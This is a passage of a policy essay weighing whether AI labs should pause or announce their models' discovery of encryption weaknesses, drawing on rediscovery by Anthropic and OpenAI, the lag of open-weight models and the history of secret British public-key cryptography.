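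A request to pause makes most sense if hardly anyone outside the American companies knows about the weaknesses or is close to finding them. A rival would then have to steal the knowledge, and there would be less to steal if the companies produced less of it. In the formula, *p* for foreign elite attackers would be close to zero, which is when silence does least harm.

Goldwasser's argument assumes that others will soon reach the same capabilities, whatever American companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". If they are right, a pause would reduce the defenders' lead without keeping the knowledge from anyone for long.

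The best public evidence on this question is that Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other. This rediscovery suggests that anyone with a good enough model could have found them. But the two companies have similar models and unusually large amounts of computing power, so their results are weaker evidence of what a developer six months behind could do. The companies also haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

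An intelligence agency might have known about the weaknesses for years without using AI. British government mathematicians had worked out public-key cryptography, the basis of secure connections on the internet, by 1973. Academics published the idea a few years later, but Britain kept its own discovery secret until 1997. There is no public evidence that anyone found these particular weaknesses earlier, but there would be none if an agency had kept them secret.

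The capability lag is only a rough guide to how long the secret could last. If the models that found the weaknesses were released in early 2027, and the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model might match them between the middle and the end of that year. But AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. If breaking encryption takes enormous computing power, mass attackers could not do it with a downloaded model alone.

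Announcing that weaknesses exist, without saying where, is a compromise between publishing and keeping silent. It gives defenders a reason to replace old encryption methods, and mass attackers can do nothing with it. But capable attackers learn from it, as from the forum post about PHP2Shell, that a search is likely to succeed. Replacing the old methods also cannot protect encrypted messages that a spy agency has already recorded, because the agency can keep its copies until it learns how to read them.
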